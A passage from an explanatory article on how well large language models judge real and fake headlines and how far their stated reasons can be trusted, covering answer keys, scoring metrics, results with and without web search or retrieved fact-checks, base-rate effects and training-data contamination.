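# Large language models as judges of real and fake headlines, and the reliability of their stated reasons

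## The task: judging a headline and giving a reason

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to produce a fitting continuation of any text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. The training text includes years of journalism, so a model can comment on a news story, and many people now ask one whether a story is true. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that millions of users rely on chatbots for verification and that professional organisations are testing the models for fact-checking too. A platform can also use software to ask a model automatically, without a reader involved, when it sorts or moderates posts.

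In its barest form the task is small. A headline goes in, and a label and a reason come out. The label (real, fake, or sometimes "not enough information") is the verdict, and the reason is the rationale. A prompt, meaning the text that a person or program sends to the model, might read: "Is this headline real or fake? Headline: State to fine drivers who idle for more than a minute. Answer in JSON with a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence rationale." JSON is a plain-text format that other software can read easily. Here is an invented answer to that invented headline:

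```json
{
  "verdict": "fake",
  "confidence": 0.82,
  "rationale": "No official source has announced such a fine, and the wording is sensational."
}
```

The model could check the rationale's claim about the headline's wording against the headline itself. It could not check the claim about official announcements unless it had web access, and nothing in the answer indicates this. The order of the fields also matters. A model writes its answer from start to finish, so here it committed to "fake" before writing its reason, though many newer models work through a draft before they answer. Whether a confidence of 0.82 means the model is right 82 times in 100 depends on its calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy.

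### Headline, claim, article, outlet

Studies of "news" test at least four different objects, and a result for one need not hold for another.

People scrolling through a feed often see only a story's headline. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, gave 40 headlines about American politics to ChatGPT 3.5, a model long since superseded. The prompt included only the headline's text, while the people in their experiment also saw each story's picture and, where there was one, its opening sentence.

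A checkable claim is a single statement that evidence can confirm or refute, usually attributed to a speaker. DeVerna and colleagues used such claims in their 2025 study and gave the models the name of each speaker. Some headlines contain one claim, while others contain two or are questions that make no claim.

A full article gives the model much more information, including names, places, quotations and a sequence of events. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested articles, using a prompt and a JSON reply much like the ones above. An outlet is a whole publisher or website, so a single rating covers thousands of stories. Claims are the most similar to headlines, so results for claims apply best to headlines. Article results need more care, because the model may have based its verdict on details that a headline leaves out.

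The idling headline leaves out a lot: it does not identify the state, the date, the law or the publisher, and it offers no evidence. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested how wording affects a model's ratings when it has little else to go on. They wrote five versions of a headline for each of 60 events, half of them real and half invented, and asked four Chinese models (DeepSeek-v4-flash, MiMo-v2.5-pro, Dots3-note-preview and LongCat-2.0) to rate on five-point scales how misleading the headline was and how severe the event was. Emotional wording combined with an approximate number raised the severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points over a neutral version of the same event. When the models also received the body of the article, the distortion in severity shrank by 54 to 80 percent. The models gave ratings, not real-or-fake verdicts, and the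 reduction applies only to severity, so it does not predict how much an article would improve a verdict. It does support the authors' request that anyone reporting on such a system state whether the model saw only headlines.

A missing date causes a different problem, because the correct answer can change from one day to the next. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025. A language model drafted the claims, and human reviewers then decided what a careful person could conclude from the evidence available on a given day. Three days before the headline date, the right label for 3,698 of the claims was "ambiguous". On the date itself, that number fell to 1,598. *LiveFact* supplies evidence with each claim, but the problem is greater for a headline given without evidence or a date, since it could come from any of those days.

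### Fake, false, misleading, unreliable

Suppose the idling headline rests on a real bill, and the bill covers only delivery lorries outside schools. Is the headline fake?

It is certainly misleading, because it says something true but leaves out the part that would change a reader's mind. A stricter judge would call it false, since most drivers face no fine. Scholars usually define "fake" more narrowly. *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) defines fake news as false information that someone spreads deliberately to deceive. The European Union's code of practice on disinformation similarly requires an intent to deceive or a hope of economic gain, along with possible public harm. A person who passes on the same falsehood in good faith is spreading misinformation. *PCoT* (2025), a paper on detecting disinformation, explains this distinction but puts misinformation and disinformation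 under a single label, and uses "Hard to say" for content that nobody can verify.

Merging them is sensible because a headline does not show its writer's motives. A careless reporter and a propagandist can write the same headline. So when a model answers "fake", it has at best judged that the content is false, even if the word "fake" in the prompt implies an intent to deceive.

The remaining label, "from an unreliable outlet", describes a publisher's habits. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, scores each site from 0 to 100 on nine pass-or-fail criteria and calls those below 60 unreliable. According to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, the criterion on false or egregiously misleading content is worth 22 points and the one on deceptive headlines is worth 10. A site that failed only the criterion on deceptive headlines would therefore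 score 90, in the band that NewsGuard describes as "Generally Credible". NewsGuard does not score satire sites, though their headlines are false by design. Microsoft warns users on a support page that the ratings apply to entire sites and not to each article. A study that labels headlines by their publisher will therefore mislabel some, such as a correct football score on an unreliable site or a false headline in a respected newspaper.

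### Where the correct labels come from

A researcher needs an answer key to say whether a model is right, and people made every key in use by a procedure with its own quirks.

The best-known rating scale comes from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) lists six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire, the last for claims that are both inaccurate and ridiculous. The middle of the scale measures missing context more than error. A Half True statement is partly accurate but omits important details, while a Mostly False one contains some truth but ignores facts that would give a different impression. A writer proposes the rating and a panel of at least three editors decides, using the information available at the time. The staff pick newsworthy claims that would make a typical person wonder whether they are true,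 so the archive has a high share of doubtful claims and is not a random sample of political speech, let alone of headlines.

Many studies reduce the six ratings to two, which makes a model look more accurate. DeVerna and colleagues cite an early test by Hoes and colleagues in which GPT-3 correctly classified nearly 70 percent of PolitiFact claims as true or false. On the full scale, it identified only 10 percent of the True claims and 47 percent of the Mostly True ones. DeVerna and colleagues kept all six ratings and added "Not Enough Information" so that a model could decline to choose.

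Studies in this area often use FakeNewsNet, a collection of articles that Shu and colleagues released in 2018. It has two parts, and researchers often take only the headlines from them. The PolitiFact part contains 432 fake and 624 real articles. The real ones come from PolitiFact's list of claims rated True and the fake ones from the site's "fake news" page, so few items come from the middle of PolitiFact's rating scale.

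The GossipCop part is much larger, with 5,323 fake and 16,817 real articles about celebrities, and its labels are odder. The GossipCop site rated entertainment stories from 0 to 10, and Shu and colleagues labelled every story that scored under 5 as fake. Almost 90 percent of the ratings fell below 5, which left too few real stories, so they collected articles from the entertainment site E! Online and labelled all of them as real. Most of the real labels therefore reflect trust in one publisher rather than a judgement about the individual story. A model could score well by recognising E! Online's house style, even if it had no information about the celebrities.

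The researchers had to do some reconstruction to get the text of the fake items, because GossipCop wrote its own headlines to state the correction, as in "Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring, Despite Report". They removed the negative words and searched the web for the remaining text to try to find the original story. This method probably matched some headlines to the wrong story.

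An answer key may also be unreliable because an algorithm helped produce it. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Misinformation with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals and Weak Supervision*, used 804 articles on the Syrian war that were labelled in two steps. People first extracted dates, places and actors to compare with a record of the conflict, and a clustering algorithm then sorted the articles into two groups. When a model disagrees with one of these labels, the label may be wrong.

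### Counting right and wrong verdicts

In a hypothetical test, a model judges whether each of 100 headlines is real or fake, when 20 are fake and 80 are real. Researchers treat "fake" as the positive class, meaning the class the test is meant to detect.

| | Verdict: fake | Verdict: real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headlines | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Real headlines | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

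The model judges 84 of the 100 headlines correctly (16 fake and 68 real), an accuracy of 84 percent. Its recall on fakes, the share of fake headlines that it catches, is 16 of 20, or 80 percent. A false positive is a real headline that the model calls fake. There are 12 of these among the 80 real headlines, a false-positive rate of 15 percent. Precision is the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct, which is 16 of 28, or 57 percent.

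F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. F1 is 0.67 for the label "fake" and 0.89 for the label "real", which has a precision of 68/72 and a recall of 68/80. Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.78, and gives both labels equal weight however many headlines each has.

Accuracy alone can make a useless model look good. A model that answered "real" every time would be right on 80 of these 100 headlines but catch no fakes, and its macro F1 would be 0.44. On the GossipCop articles, it would be 76 percent accurate.

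Precision also depends on how common fakes are. Half of the 40 headlines that DeVerna and colleagues used in 2023 were false, but fakes are much rarer in ordinary news. If the model in the table judged 1,000 headlines, only 20 of them fake, it would still catch 16 but would also flag 147 real ones, so about nine in ten of its "fake" verdicts would be wrong.

Studies score abstentions differently. In their 2025 study, DeVerna and colleagues left "Not Enough Information" out of macro F1 because it was not the correct label for any claim in their set. Xu and colleagues treated "ambiguous" as a third label that could be correct or incorrect, and averaged over all three labels. A macro F1 over six PolitiFact ratings is harsher than a two-label or three-label score, because it penalises "Mostly True" for a True claim as heavily as "Pants on Fire". Scores from these different schemes should therefore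 not be ranked together.

### Ways of putting the question

Most of the tests are zero-shot, meaning the model gets an instruction and the item but no worked examples or training for the task. In 2023 DeVerna and colleagues imitated an ordinary user with a prompt that began "I saw something today that claimed", followed by the headline and a question about whether it was likely to be true. ChatGPT answered in free prose, and three of the researchers independently coded each reply as true, unsure or false. Leite and colleagues also let the model answer freely, then used software to search the reply for a label, with a second prompt as a fallback. A fixed JSON format removes the need for this interpretation, but it forces the model to choose a single label even when a free answer would have been hedged.

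A model can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Lai took 249 real entertainment articles that DeepSeek-V3.2 had labelled fake and sent them to the model again, at the setting that should minimise randomness. The model changed its label for 94 of them. Because the sample contained only articles the model had misjudged, it probably leans towards borderline cases and exaggerates how often an ordinary verdict would flip. Even so, a single answer from a chatbot is weaker evidence of the model's judgement than it looks.

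In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before giving the verdict. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in the 2025 study, are trained to do this without being asked. Because the reasoning comes first, it can influence the verdict, unlike a reason written afterwards.

Retrieval supplies the model with documents. The model may search the web itself, or software may search a chosen database and paste the closest matches into the prompt. DeVerna and colleagues built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the models the three, six or nine summaries nearest in meaning to each claim. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the setup tests whether a model can pick out and apply a published fact-check. That skill is useful, but it doesn't help with headlines that no one has fact-checked yet.

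With retrieval, the model in the idling example could have searched for an announcement before writing that there was none. Without retrieval, it might still have reached the right verdict, "fake", because the headline sounded like clickbait, and mentioned official sources because explanations of this kind usually do. A rationale can be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, without being grounded in true statements that support the verdict or faithful to what produced the verdict. The table of 100 headlines doesn't record any of these three properties. Anyone who relies on such an answer needs to know whether the verdict is right and whether the stated reason is the real one.

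## How often the verdicts are right

A model's accuracy depends more on the resources it has when it answers than on which company built it. In the largest comparison, published in 2025, DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models on the same claims under several conditions. They used 6,137 claims from PolitiFact's archive for 2007 to October 2024, after removing the few for which at least one model returned an error. Each model received one claim at a time and had to rate it on the six-label scale or abstain, and to justify its answer. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

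The table gives macro F1 scores for eight of the 15 models. In the search column, the scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are from the separate search versions that OpenAI offered.

| Model | Memory alone | With web search | With six fact-check summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 |
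| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 |

### Memory alone

Without search or documents, a model can draw only on what it retained from training. The nine standard models (those without special training in reasoning) scored between 0.14 and 0.32. Picking one of the six ratings at random would score about 0.16 on these claims, so the two smallest Llama models did slightly worse than chance. About 31 percent of the claims are rated False, so always answering "False" would give an accuracy of about 31 percent. GPT-4o's accuracy was 27 percent, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 32 percent, did better than always answering "False". PolitiFact's articles are free to read online and were probably in the training data of many of these models, but the models evidently did not retain enough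 of them to reproduce the ratings.

Choosing among six labels is harder than choosing between two, partly because random guessing is right only one time in six instead of half the time. The bigger difficulty is that neighboring labels are hard to tell apart. If a senator says that a bill cuts taxes for every family, and 95 families in 100 would pay less, PolitiFact's editors might rate the claim Mostly True or Half True, depending on how much weight they give to the five families that wouldn't. A model that knew every detail of the bill would still have to predict that choice, and macro F1 counts a rating one step away as an error like any other. Two-label studies avoid most of these disputes by dropping the middle ratings or merging them into one of the two labels.

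AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, counted claims rated True or Mostly True as true and those rated False or Pants on Fire as false, and left out the ratings in between. On 10 October 2026 they sent 800 such claims to seven commercial models. They mainly studied whether the job of the person posting a claim sways the verdict, but they also measured accuracy with no details about the poster. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true claims the model labels true and the share of false claims it labels false. Random guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.62, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.63 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest at 0.79. The other four, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, fell in between.

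These appear to be the newest models with a published score on this kind of task. There seems to be no accuracy test yet of the flagship models that the large developers released in the autumn of 2026, and the scores above may not apply to them. The claims come from a collection that researchers published in 2018, so PolitiFact's verdicts on them had been online for years before the companies trained the tested models, which would tend to inflate the scores.

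Small models can reach similar scores when choosing between two labels. *MANTIS* (2026) reports an average macro F1 of 0.69 for four models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that labelled 1,350 Chinese news items zero-shot. Military news was generally easier for them than news about education or disasters. The score does not show that these models are better fact-checkers than GPT-4o, which scored 0.26, because the tests differed in number of labels, language and material.

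All of these tests used claims or longer items, but Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues tested models on headline-length text in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2026). They used FakeNewsNet, and the test items averaged 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their 23,196 items match the full size of FakeNewsNet, about 95 percent of which comes from GossipCop, so this is mainly a test on celebrity headlines. With a simple zero-shot prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right on 32 percent of the test items, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33 percent and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct on 54 percent. Since 74 percent of the headlines are labeled "true", a program that always answered "true" would have beaten all three.

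The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the scores may be misleadingly low. Maggini and colleagues also gave the models Spanish and Portuguese articles, half of them true and half fake, and zero-shot accuracy ranged from about 15 to 44 percent. Random guessing would score about 50 percent on such a set, so something besides ignorance must have lowered the scores. The models may have leaned systematically toward the wrong answer, or they may have had trouble with the answer format, since the researchers counted any answer their software could not read as wrong, though they describe such answers as few. The results still show that small open models of 2024 are poor judges of celebrity headlines without help.

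### Reasoning before the answer

DeVerna and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering helped a little. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.38, against 0.26 for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31, against 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini scored only 0.01 higher than GPT-4o, and Google's reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.03 lower than the standard version. The best of the reasoning models, o1, chose the right rating for only 42 percent of the claims.

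This is what one would expect if the models' problem is a lack of information. A model that has not memorized whether a governor signed a certain bill in 2013 cannot find out by reasoning longer. Reasoning can help with other parts of the task, such as noticing that a statistic is correct but covers only one year. DeVerna and colleagues reach the same conclusion by showing how much scores rise once the models have the information.

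A step-by-step prompt helped more on the FakeNewsNet headlines. Maggini and colleagues had the models work through a checklist before answering, with items such as vague sourcing, emotional language, framing, and the likely audience. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy rose from 54 to 68 percent, their best prompting result on these headlines, but still below the 74 percent that answering "true" every time would achieve. In most of their other tasks the step-by-step prompt was not the best choice, and a codebook, which lists explicit criteria for each label, usually did better. Most items on the checklist concern how a text sounds, and a 16-token headline offers little else to examine. The gain therefore shows that the model changed how it weighed tone and wording, but it is little evidence that the model knew more about the celebrities.

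### Web search

The companies differed most in how search affected their models' scores. GPT-4o Search scored 0.76, nearly three times the score of GPT-4o without search, and GPT-4o mini Search scored 0.57. Google's two search-enabled models scored lower than the same models without search. The moderate benefit of search that DeVerna and colleagues report combines large gains for OpenAI's models with small losses for Google's, and hardly any single model had a moderate gain.

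The links in the answers help explain the split. Of 6,137 answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash with search, 14 contained a link, and the reasoning version gave none. GPT-4o Search gave at least one link in 64 percent of its answers. It linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim in 46 percent of all its answers, and GPT-4o mini Search did so in 44 percent.

In nearly half of its answers, the better search model had found a published verdict on the claim. A reader who asks about an old claim would want that. But the score of 0.76 combines two abilities, finding a published verdict and working out a verdict from other evidence, and only the second would help with a headline from this morning.

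PolitiFact was also the site that both GPT search models cited most. FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN followed, along with government sites such as those of the US Senate and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By category, the models cited fact-checking sites most, then news outlets, then government sites. Most of the cited sites had high NewsGuard scores, and they tended to lean left. DeVerna and colleagues measured leaning by who shared links to a site on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, on a scale from -1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). Citations were most concentrated around -0.3, which is PolitiFact's score, but the remaining citations still leaned left when the researchers excluded PolitiFact.

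Their introduction calls this a strong liberal bias, a stronger claim than the measurement supports. The scale describes a site's audience rather than its content, and many government sites and news agencies probably have audiences that lean to one side. The researchers mention another possible explanation, that accuracy and political leaning correlate among the available sources. They also note that in either case, a conservative reader who checks the links may see a list of sites that mostly Democrats share and distrust a correct verdict.

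In *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025) tested whether search improves models' verdicts without access to published fact-checks. They used claims that professional fact-checkers such as AFP, PolitiFact and Snopes had rated, and reduced the ratings to true and false. The open models, with at most 70 billion parameters, could search Google or Wikipedia, but the researchers restricted Google to results from before the date of the claim to exclude later fact-checks. The retrieved material did not significantly improve the verdicts.

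Weaker models and a different search procedure may explain part of the contrast with GPT-4o Search. Earlier work is also mixed. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Quelle and Bovet in which a custom Google search improved two-label verdicts, but results on the six-label scale stayed low and erratic. Still, the pattern is consistent with search helping a great deal when somebody has already checked the claim, and much less when nobody has.

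#### The NPR and NewsGuard test

Most people use a chatbot through its website or app, where the company decides how search works and may change it at any time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of chatbots used this way. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China or Iran, or people aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote two questions in English, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and a leading one that assumed the falsehood was true. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard staff typed all 30 questions into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access, for a total of 180 answers.

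NPR then compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact-checks. Three conditions decided each case:

- The opening gave an accurate yes or no, or challenged the false premise directly.
- The body analysed the premise or the sourcing accurately at some point.
- The answer arrived at the correct conclusion.

An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunk. One that met none was a complete fail, and one that met only some was "muddled". NPR treated both muddled answers and complete fails as failures.

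The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise. Meta AI did worse when asked about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to a report in the magazine Le Point, but the magazine had published no such report, and the claim came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI said in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, but a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have believed the story.

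NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, using a narrower definition of failure. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, though Bing displayed a summary for fewer than half of the questions. DuckDuckGo's results were between the two.

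Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that few people ask questions like these. The first objection has some merit, because NPR's rule is strict about how an answer begins. The second applies to most tests of fact-checking, and results on Kremlin narratives may not carry over to headlines about local crime or a celebrity divorce. The test favoured the chatbots in one respect, because NewsGuard had already written fact-checks of these narratives. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich who has run similar audits, told NPR that chatbots give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Claude's failed answers in the NPR test cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did, which fits his account.

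A more basic limit is that every narrative in the test was false, so a chatbot that answered every question with "No, this is disinformation" would have received a perfect score. The test measures something close to recall, the share of fakes a chatbot catches, but not how often it would have rejected a true story about a shelled monastery.

### Curated fact-checks

The models scored highest when DeVerna and colleagues put summaries of the relevant fact-checks in the prompt. With six summaries, DeepSeek-V3's macro F1 rose from 0.25 to 0.89 and GPT-4o's from 0.26 to 0.90. GPT-4o Search, which could also use the web, reached 0.92, the best result in the study. Across all models and settings, macro F1 rose by an average of 233 percent. The number of summaries made little difference, because the right one was among the top three for 96 percent of the claims and among the top six for 98 percent.

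Because the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts and the database covered every claim in the test, a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying the verdict at the end. Fontana and colleagues' results on a separate task are consistent with this. Their open models did well at telling whether an article was about a given claim, and at judging a claim when given the fact-check. DeVerna and colleagues did not test summaries without the verdicts, so it remains unclear whether a model could weigh raw evidence, such as a budget table or the text of a bill, and reach the same verdict as PolitiFact's editors.

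Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, scored only 0.38 even when it just had to copy the verdict from the prompt. GPT-4o Search with summaries recognised 98 percent of the False claims but only 64 percent of those rated Pants on Fire. It probably rated most of the remaining Pants on Fire claims "False", a milder label, since that was the only one it overused. In a two-label test this would not count as a mistake.

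The scores also don't distinguish wrong labels from missing ones. With six summaries, DeepSeek-V3 had a macro precision of 0.97 but an accuracy of 0.85, a gap that is only possible if most of its misses were abstentions. When it gave a rating, it was nearly always right, which for many uses is better than an accuracy of 85 percent suggests.

The models were poor at judging when to abstain. DeVerna and colleagues counted "Not Enough Information" as correct when the matching fact-check summary was absent from the prompt, and as wrong when it was present. Both precision and recall for the label were low, meaning that the models often gave a rating when the summary was missing and often declined to give one when it was there. This hardly affected the overall scores, because the summary was absent in only about 3 percent of cases. But on the day a new story appears, there is usually no fact-check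 to retrieve, so a system built this way would depend on the model abstaining correctly, which was the weakest part of its performance.

### True news is harder to confirm

In several of these studies, the models did worse at accepting true items than at rejecting false ones, a difference that overall scores don't show.

One of the main findings Fontana and colleagues report is that their open models had particular trouble confirming factual claims, and that RoBERTa did better. RoBERTa is an older and much smaller language model that cannot hold a conversation, but researchers can train it to sort texts into categories. In the test by AlDahoul and Zaki, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 called 68 to 70 percent of the true claims false. Their balanced accuracies imply that they caught well over 90 percent of the false claims, so their errors reflect a strong tendency to call claims false more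 than random misjudgment.

Llama 3.2 3B, at the bottom of DeVerna and colleagues' ranking, shows the same tilt. From memory alone, it identified practically none of the 639 claims rated True, and it rated roughly 70 percent of all claims "Mostly False". Results on headlines suggest the same tilt. If 74 percent of the FakeNewsNet headlines were real and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged only 33 percent of all the headlines correctly, it must have got at least 55 percent of the real ones wrong, even if it missed every fake.

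The reason for this tilt is less certain. One plausible cause is that false claims often have a published debunking, while few people write articles to confirm ordinary true statements. Fontana and colleagues started with 60,000 fact-checked claims, 90 percent of which were classed as false, partly because fact-checkers seek out doubtful claims and partly because the researchers counted mixed ratings as false. A model that has read much of this material may have learned that a claim somebody wants checked is usually wrong. The prompt could also contribute, since casting the model as a fact-checker or a "fake news expert" invites suspicion. These studies do not separate the two explanations. The tilt may also vary by subject, so Lai compared false positives on real entertainment stories with those on real hard news.

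PolitiFact's true claims are ones that made a typical person wonder whether they were true, so they sound more doubtful than most true headlines. A model that rejects 70 percent of them might accept nearly all reports of football results and interest-rate decisions. But readers who ask a chatbot about a headline have usually wondered about it too, so the PolitiFact figures may be roughly right for them.

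### Training a model for the task

Apart from RoBERTa, the models discussed so far had no special preparation for the task. Researchers can also fine-tune a model by continuing its training on thousands of labelled examples of the task. Maggini and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on ten datasets in five languages, and fine-tuning usually did better. On the FakeNewsNet headlines, a version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training reached 94.5 percent accuracy after fine-tuning on 18,556 headlines, and RoBERTa-large reached 89 percent. The best prompted result was 68 percent. Putting worked examples in the prompt, which requires no further training, did not close the gap, and adding more of them sometimes made the verdicts worse.

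The fine-tuned model may have outperformed the prompted models because it learned the house style of E! Online, the source of most of the real headlines. It was trained on thousands of headlines from the same collection as the test, so its higher score doesn't show that fine-tuned models can tell true headlines from false ones and prompted models can't.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a popular collection of about 45,000 articles on which trained classifiers regularly score around 99 percent. It audited four simple classifiers, and the best reached 99.1 percent. The news agency tag "(Reuters)" occurs in 99.2 percent of the real articles and 0.04 percent of the fake ones, so a rule that looked only for that tag would sort about 99.6 percent of the original articles correctly. These are full articles, and FakeNewsNet's headlines contain no marker this crude. Even so, a high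 score after training on one collection is weak evidence of accuracy on headlines from other publishers, which only a test on those publishers can establish.

Fine-tuning can still be useful to a platform that moderates a stable stream of posts, because the platform does not need a general judge of truth. If fakes in that stream share a style, a model that recognises the style is useful for as long as the style lasts. Maggini and colleagues also tested only modest-sized models because of cost and hardware, so they did not compare fine-tuned small models with the strongest prompted ones of 2026.

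### Slanted and misleading headlines

A headline can mislead without being false, as the idling headline did in the case where the bill covered only delivery lorries. To catch that, a model must judge what impression the headline leaves and what the full story would contain. Maggini and colleagues tested a related ability, whether models can recognise hyperpartisan headlines, which they describe as misleading coverage of real events with a strong partisan bias. The headlines came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing American newspapers between 2014 and 2023 and averaged 13 tokens.

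Here the small models did far better without training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 74 percent of the headlines correctly with a simple prompt and 81 percent with nine random examples, close to the 85 percent of a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. The same Llama model was correct on only 33 percent of real and fake headlines. Loaded words and blame are visible in a headline, but evidence that a celebrity did not get engaged has to come from outside it. Maggini and colleagues also suspect that models need more knowledge of the world to detect fake news than better definitions can give them.

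The 81 percent is not a success rate for misleading headlines in general. A furious headline may be accurate, while the calm idling headline leaves most drivers with a false belief. The nearest measurements for calm but misleading headlines are the middle ratings on PolitiFact's scale, which mark missing context. Models working from memory alone do badly at assigning the scale's six labels overall. A model that has the headline but not the story often has no way to detect what was left out.

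### What a "fake" verdict is worth

Suppose a model catches 90 percent of fake headlines and wrongly flags 20 percent of real ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 85 percent, which is a respectable result. How far should a reader trust it when it answers "fake"?

That depends on how many of the headlines it sees are fake. If half of 1,000 headlines are fake, the model catches 450 of the 500 fakes and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 real ones. Out of 550 "fake" verdicts, 450 are right, or 82 percent. If only 5 percent are fake, the model catches 45 of the 50 fakes but flags 190 of the 950 real headlines. Now 45 out of 235 "fake" verdicts are right, which is 19 percent. The model has not changed at all. In general,

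precision = (recall × share of fakes) / (recall × share of fakes + false-positive rate × share of real headlines).

"Real" verdicts, unlike "fake" ones, are right more often when fake headlines are rarer. When half of the headlines are fake, 89 percent of the "real" verdicts are right, and when 5 percent are fake, more than 99 percent are. The second figure is high largely because 95 percent of the headlines were real to begin with.

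If 5 percent of headlines are fake, the model would have to cut its false-positive rate from 20 percent to under 5, while still catching 90 percent of the fakes, for even half of its "fake" verdicts to be right. The weaker commercial models in the October 2026 test fall far short of this. A model that catches 93 percent of fakes and flags 69 percent of real items would be right in about 7 percent of its "fake" verdicts, only slightly more than the 5 percent it would get by flagging headlines at random. The weaker models' false-positive rate is probably lower on ordinary headlines than on PolitiFact's contested claims, but nobody has published a rate for ordinary headlines.

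Almost none of the test collections resemble an ordinary news feed. Fakes make up 26 percent of FakeNewsNet, about half of the collection with the Reuters mark and all of the NPR test. The share is much smaller on a platform that screens every post, so most of the posts it flags will be real news unless its false-positive rate is very low. When someone asks a chatbot about a suspicious headline, a verdict of "fake" is more likely to be right, because that headline is more likely to be fake than a random one. The same model with the same settings can therefore be fairly useful to that reader but nearly useless as an automatic filter.

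## Remembered events, new events and the knowledge cutoff

A model can label a headline correctly because its training data covered the event, or because it infers from other information whether the event is likely to have happened. Most test scores mix these two abilities. In December 2022 the English seaside town of Scarborough cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks to avoid distressing a visiting walrus. The headline sounds invented, but a model whose training data includes the news coverage can label it real without judging how plausible it is. A model trained a year earlier would have to rely mostly on how odd the story sounds. A score that mostly reflects memory is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle this morning's news, which its training data cannot include.

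Even a model that remembers an event may still misjudge a headline about it. In *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 30,706 articles that contain only real events, and made some of the articles false by putting the events in the wrong order. Their example is a claim that the congressman Adam Schiff described a call between President Trump and Ukraine's president before the White House released its memorandum of it. Both things happened, but the memorandum came out a day before Schiff spoke. A model that checked each event separately would accept the claim. The collection consists of full articles, but a headline such as "Senator sold shares before secret briefing" could mislead in the same way.

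### Old test sets and recycled claims

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test items or their answers. The risk is high for FakeNewsNet and PolitiFact's archive because both have been online for years. Contamination raises scores by widely varying amounts. *DCR* (2025) examines LIAR2, a set of statements from 2007 to 2023 with six labels. Qwen2.5-7B, which was probably trained on related material, started at 24 percent accuracy. After the researchers deliberately exposed models to the test data, the best of them still reached only 45 to 50 percent.

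One remedy is to test models on claims published after their knowledge cutoff, the date after which their training data contains little or nothing, though these claims can still be about older facts. The walrus story, for example, circulated again in December 2025, and fact-checkers wrote about it then.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, measured how common such claims are. They collected 901 claims that fact-checkers had covered in the last three months of 2025 and asked six models to write a fact-check of each from memory. Software extracted the factual statements from each model's text and from the professional fact-check, then paired them one to one in the way that gave the highest total similarity:

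contamination score = total similarity of the pairs / number of statements in the professional fact-check

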